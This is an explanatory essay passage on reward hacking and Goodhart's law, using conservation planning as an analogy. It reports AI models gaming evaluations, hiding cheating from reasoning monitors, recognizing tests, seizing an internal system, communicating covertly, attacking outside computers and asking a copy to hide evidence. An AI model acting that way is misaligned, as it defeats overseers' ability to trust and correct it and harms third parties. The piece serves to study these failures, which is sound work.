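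All of these rewards are proxies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between what developers want and the reward they use. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives an early example in which a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. More recently, the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

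### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its link to the goal.

In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus an error, so choosing the highest values also chooses large errors. A planner makes this mistake by picking the site with the highest estimated value from 100 equally valuable sites. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers containing these words above similar answers without them. Training for a high score therefore also selected for the signal's error.

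*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form the easiest to beat because a statistical correction can allow for the error, much as planners can move noisy survey estimates towards the average. That works for random errors, but the goblin signal erred in the same direction every time, so moving all its scores towards the average would still have left goblins with the highest scores.

In the extremal form, optimization leads to unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. A species' presence is usually a fair sign that a site suits it, but the smallest sets of reserves tended to include species at the edges of their ranges. Similarly, passing tests is a fair sign that code works when people write it in good faith. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) classifies 2,243 recorded runs with hollow implementations as extremal. A hollow implementation is code that satisfies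 the checker without doing the job.

The causal form arises when someone changes the measure without changing whatever linked it to the goal. In the invented wood, nest boxes increased the number of owls but did not increase the number of beetles. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that was rewarded for surface features of its answers. Every feature shifted in the rewarded direction, and the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers, but the true reward stayed near zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had described the same mechanism using the example of length. Informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative.

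The adversarial form involves another agent with its own goals. In conservation, for example, governments can raise their protected percentage by relabelling land already under conservation. *Scaling Laws* treated this form as unlikely in its own experiments because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate their reward deliberately. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR was estimating how long tasks could be, in hours of skilled human work, before the model's success rate fell to 50%. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

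It is not always clear that such a model has a goal of its own. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier coding models hard problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for them, first in the project's history, then in its underlying database, then across the whole file system. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. If so, the search is a habit, which would make it less like a government's strategy.

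### When the objective leaves something out

The cheapest reserve plans often failed because their objective omitted threat. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about such omissions. In their model, a designer values several attributes of the world, but the objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The optimizer can then gain by taking resources from any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum. If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum.

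Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and adds up the four scores. The squares of the scores cannot total more than 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at about 3.7 each and the other two at 6, for a total of 19.5 (these starting values are invented). The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. As the optimizer raises them equally, the total value first climbs to 20, when all four scores are 5, so an early check would have found that the objective was working. The total then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

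Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under stronger assumptions, the designer's loss can become arbitrarily large. Any change to the world, if taken far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable, which can follow from diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low, and the optimizer must keep pursuing the same objective.

Reserve planning satisfies only some of these assumptions. Suppose a planner has 10 to spend and, as in the earlier example, safe sites cost 1 and threatened ones cost 5. A solver that maximizes represented habitat selects ten safe sites, so avoided loss falls to zero, its minimum, as the theorem predicts. But if both kinds of site cost the same, avoiding the threatened ones would not increase represented habitat.

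The stronger result is harder to apply to an AI system. A useless set of reserves normally leaves the habitat no worse off than no reserves would, although it can cause a net loss by displacing clearing onto other land. An AI system that can act on many parts of the world may have no comparable limit on the harm it can do.

### When a correlated proxy fails

Designers often check a proxy by measuring how well it correlates with the goal. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this can mislead them. A model can give three answers to a question.

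| Answer | How often the model gives it before optimization | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between reward and quality is high, about 0.88, because answer C is rare. But C has the highest reward and the lowest quality, so a strong optimizer will choose it every time.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out how much a correlation can guarantee. They start from a base policy, meaning the system's behaviour before optimization, and define reward hacking as ending up with less true reward than the base policy earned. They prove that:

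true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

The gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, r is the correlation, and D measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. For a model that always gives one answer, D is 1 divided by that answer's original frequency, minus 1. If the model always gives answer A, D is about 1 and the formula guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.5. The actual gain is 1.0. If the model always gives answer C, D is 49 and the formula guarantees only that quality falls by no more than 2.4. The actual loss is 2.2.

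This suggests adding a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour to the objective. Laidlaw and colleagues tested such a penalty in five simulations. Higher scores are better, and each row has its own scale.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy optimized freely | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
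| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed. The optimized self-driving cars blocked the slip roads, which kept the motorway fast and left other drivers waiting indefinitely. The penalty prevented this and improved on the base policy in every task. But the table shows the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward for each task, and a designer could not normally see that reward.

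The harm from optimizing a flawed measure depends partly on how its errors behave at the extremes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the damage is slight. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores, so optimizing harder makes the result worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a case in which the goal has more extreme values than the error, and optimization stays useful. So not every proxy becomes harmful, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out. But designers seldom know which case they face, because extreme errors are rare in their data.

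In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that judge only outcomes, and ask how much a designer must specify to make one safe for a very capable optimizer. Because most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, the designer has to convey enough information to identify many safe ones. For a coding agent, they suggest, this might mean millions or billions. However, their proof assumes that a designer's view of one kind of outcome reveals nothing about any other kind. Human preferences are more regular than that, so the real requirement may be much smaller. They also prove that weak enough optimization can bring gains even with little information, but do not show how a designer would find the right strength.

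*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), studies the error of rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were the goal. In its example, a system spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state worth −1 and then a final state worth M, which sends it back to the start. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, repeating the circuit earns about 0.97 per step on average. If the reward instead counts the intermediate state as 5, because it looks like progress, repeating the circuit earns about 1.03 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The optimizer therefore stays there, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

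Reward models can learn this error from people's choices. Someone comparing two unfinished attempts will often prefer the one that has ended in a promising position, and the reward model may then reward the position itself. In an experiment with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect problems wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat. A conservation agency that earns credit for every hectare it designates faces much the same problem.

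### State the difference wanted and test the proxy

Someone writing an objective for an AI system should first state what difference the system is supposed to make, and compared with what. In the traffic task, the aim was shorter journeys than ordinary human driving produces, and high speed was only a sign of that. AI researchers can use the base policy as the counterfactual, and in all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, comparing the system with that policy exposed the failure. Outside a simulation, someone still has to measure the true result. If the base policy is poor, a system can also beat it and still do harm.

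The next step is to test the proxy on concerns that nobody used to build it, as ecologists test a surrogate on held-out species. *HARVE* (2026) provides 1,203 pairs of answers for testing reward models. Each pair contains a good answer and a version with the same length, structure and tone but one added flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. A reward model that scores the flawed answer higher has failed on that concern.

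Such a test covers only the flaws its makers thought of, and good behaviour can also be misleading. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier models in simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. The models scored highly on the reward but worse on the hidden objective, and some of their apparently safe behaviour came from misunderstanding the task.

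### Inspect the optimum and question the costs

Average performance reveals little about the solution an optimizer will choose. Reserve planners can look at the best map before anyone buys land. Similarly, AI developers can train a trial system hard against the proxy and read its highest-scoring outputs. In the three-answer example, reading the top answer would reveal a problem that the correlation of 0.88 did not show. In *Better Call Reward*, tracking the true reward separately exposed the failure during training.

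But a stronger optimizer may later find a different exploit. Developers also have too much output to read, so they use other AI systems to screen it, including the reasoning that many models write down before they answer. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that when instructions forbade hacking, models often hid or disguised it in this reasoning. Rogero adds that training a model against such a monitor can teach it to conceal its intentions while still cheating. Developers who want to inspect the reasoning therefore have a strong reason not to base rewards on it.

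Cost terms involve judgements about value, even though they can look like neutral accounting. Plans that minimized lost fishing income tended to leave the busiest waters open. In the insulin task, the proxy prioritized cutting the cost of insulin, and the optimized system harmed the simulated patients' health far more than the base policy did. Leaving a cost out is also a judgement, as in the pandemic task, where the proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions. Developers can train versions with different cost weights and show the results to whoever is accountable for the choice. The experiments show how much a bad weight can matter, but they cannot determine how much money a given improvement in health is worth.

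### Choose the form and compare several solutions

The way a formula combines scores determines which trade-offs the optimizer can make. Suppose answer X scores 100 for style and 4 for accuracy, while answer Y scores 49 for each. Adding the scores favours X, by 104 to 98. Adding their square roots, which gives diminishing returns, favours Y, by 14 to 12. Requiring a minimum accuracy of 25 rules X out. A minimum is suitable when no gain elsewhere should justify a harm. A weighted sum is suitable for qualities that people would exchange at a steady rate, and diminishing returns are suitable when one quality could otherwise dominate the rest.

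AI researchers can impose floors through constrained reinforcement learning, which optimizes a reward subject to limits. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this only moves the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the limits. A limit in the formula is still stronger than an instruction in the prompt. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR in which a model hacked its reward in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* found that prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking during training but did not prevent it.

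No curve can protect something the formula omits, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result holds for any continuous objective that rises with each attribute it includes. They suggest requiring the system to leave all the omitted attributes unchanged. In their model, this guarantees that gains on the proxy are real gains, but a designer would have to prevent side effects on a large number of attributes, most of them unknown.

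Planners also ask their software for several good plans. AI developers can similarly train or run a system several times and compare what it does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends reporting the number of independent runs, whether the system could inspect the tests, and whether it still cheats once the loophole is closed. A single run can miss rare behaviour. In one evaluation, Anthropic found two runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had recovered the answer key and sixteen in which it had tried and failed.

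Repeated runs help developers detect reward hacking but are less useful for fixing it. Nearly all the models in Gui's study looked for the answers, so the behaviour would not have looked unusual in a comparison of different developers' models. Reserve planners have the same problem when a mistake in the map, like the frog in the car park, affects every plan.

### Measure independently and keep the power to revise

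People who did not build a system should also measure its results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Independent researchers can also study ordinary use. According to Rogero, the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken review, found high rates of both, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

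Outside evaluators can still lack independence or a reliable way to measure a model's abilities. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also declined to endorse any of its estimates of the model's abilities, because they depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating.

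Finally, designers need to be able to change the objective after they see its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision can guarantee improvement, provided each revision includes the attributes that matter most at that moment, the system wastes no resources, and it changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer revises the objective. If the system might waste resources, the safest policy in their model is to switch it off immediately.

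Two cases at OpenAI show why speed matters. The company removed the reward that favoured goblins, but *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had already begun training by the time OpenAI found the cause. Rogero describes a more serious case from the summer of 2026. OpenAI discovered that models in training had taken control of an internal software system. It revoked their access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to use the system to communicate, and soon afterwards they began attacking other organizations' computers, apparently to cheat on their tests.

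### Where the comparison fails

A reserve solver only calculates a plan. It cannot clear a forest, alter a survey or work out what the planners want to hear. People examine the plan, argue about it and usually take years to carry it out, so they can discover a bad objective before it does any harm.

An AI agent may act before anyone has read its plan, and its actions can affect the evidence used to judge its performance. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI's incident reports included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A system may therefore do well on a test only because it recognized the test. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

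A government trying to meet an area target is a closer parallel to an AI system. Officials know what the indicator counts, choose their own actions and control some of the data. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) similarly compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, since neither can write down everything they want. The parallel with governments supports independent measurement and minimums that are hard to meet with token measures. But governments answer to courts, newspapers and voters, and they usually act slowly enough for others to object. An AI system can make thousands of attempts in the time a ministry needs to draw one boundary.

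The effect of an objective is often easier to measure in AI than in conservation. AI researchers can return a model to the same starting point, change one instruction and run it again, whereas nobody can rerun a country's last decade without its area target.

### Goals that nobody specified

These steps help someone write a better objective, but a trained system may not pursue the objective its designers wrote. Marxan calculates directly with its formula, whereas training a neural network strengthens whatever produced high-scoring behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model with the goal of helping its users, one with the goal of satisfying its grader, and one that behaves well only while it predicts that it will be graded could all get the highest score, but they would act differently once the grading stopped. Even a perfect reward could not distinguish them if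 all three behaved well whenever it applied.

OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested for one such goal in 2026. OpenAI explains that they trained a model on invented documents in which the grader had one preference and the user or developer had the opposite one. Without this conflict, a model might have followed the grader because it assumed the user wanted the same thing. Rogero reports that the model, o3, strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. A better grader would improve the behaviour of a model like this one, which follows whatever the grader rewards. It would help much less with a model that had learned some unrelated goal.

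Anthropic found that models that learned to hack their rewards also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this deception and sabotage, although the remedy is incomplete and researchers do not fully understand why it works. The reward stayed the same, so its formula alone did not determine what the models learned.
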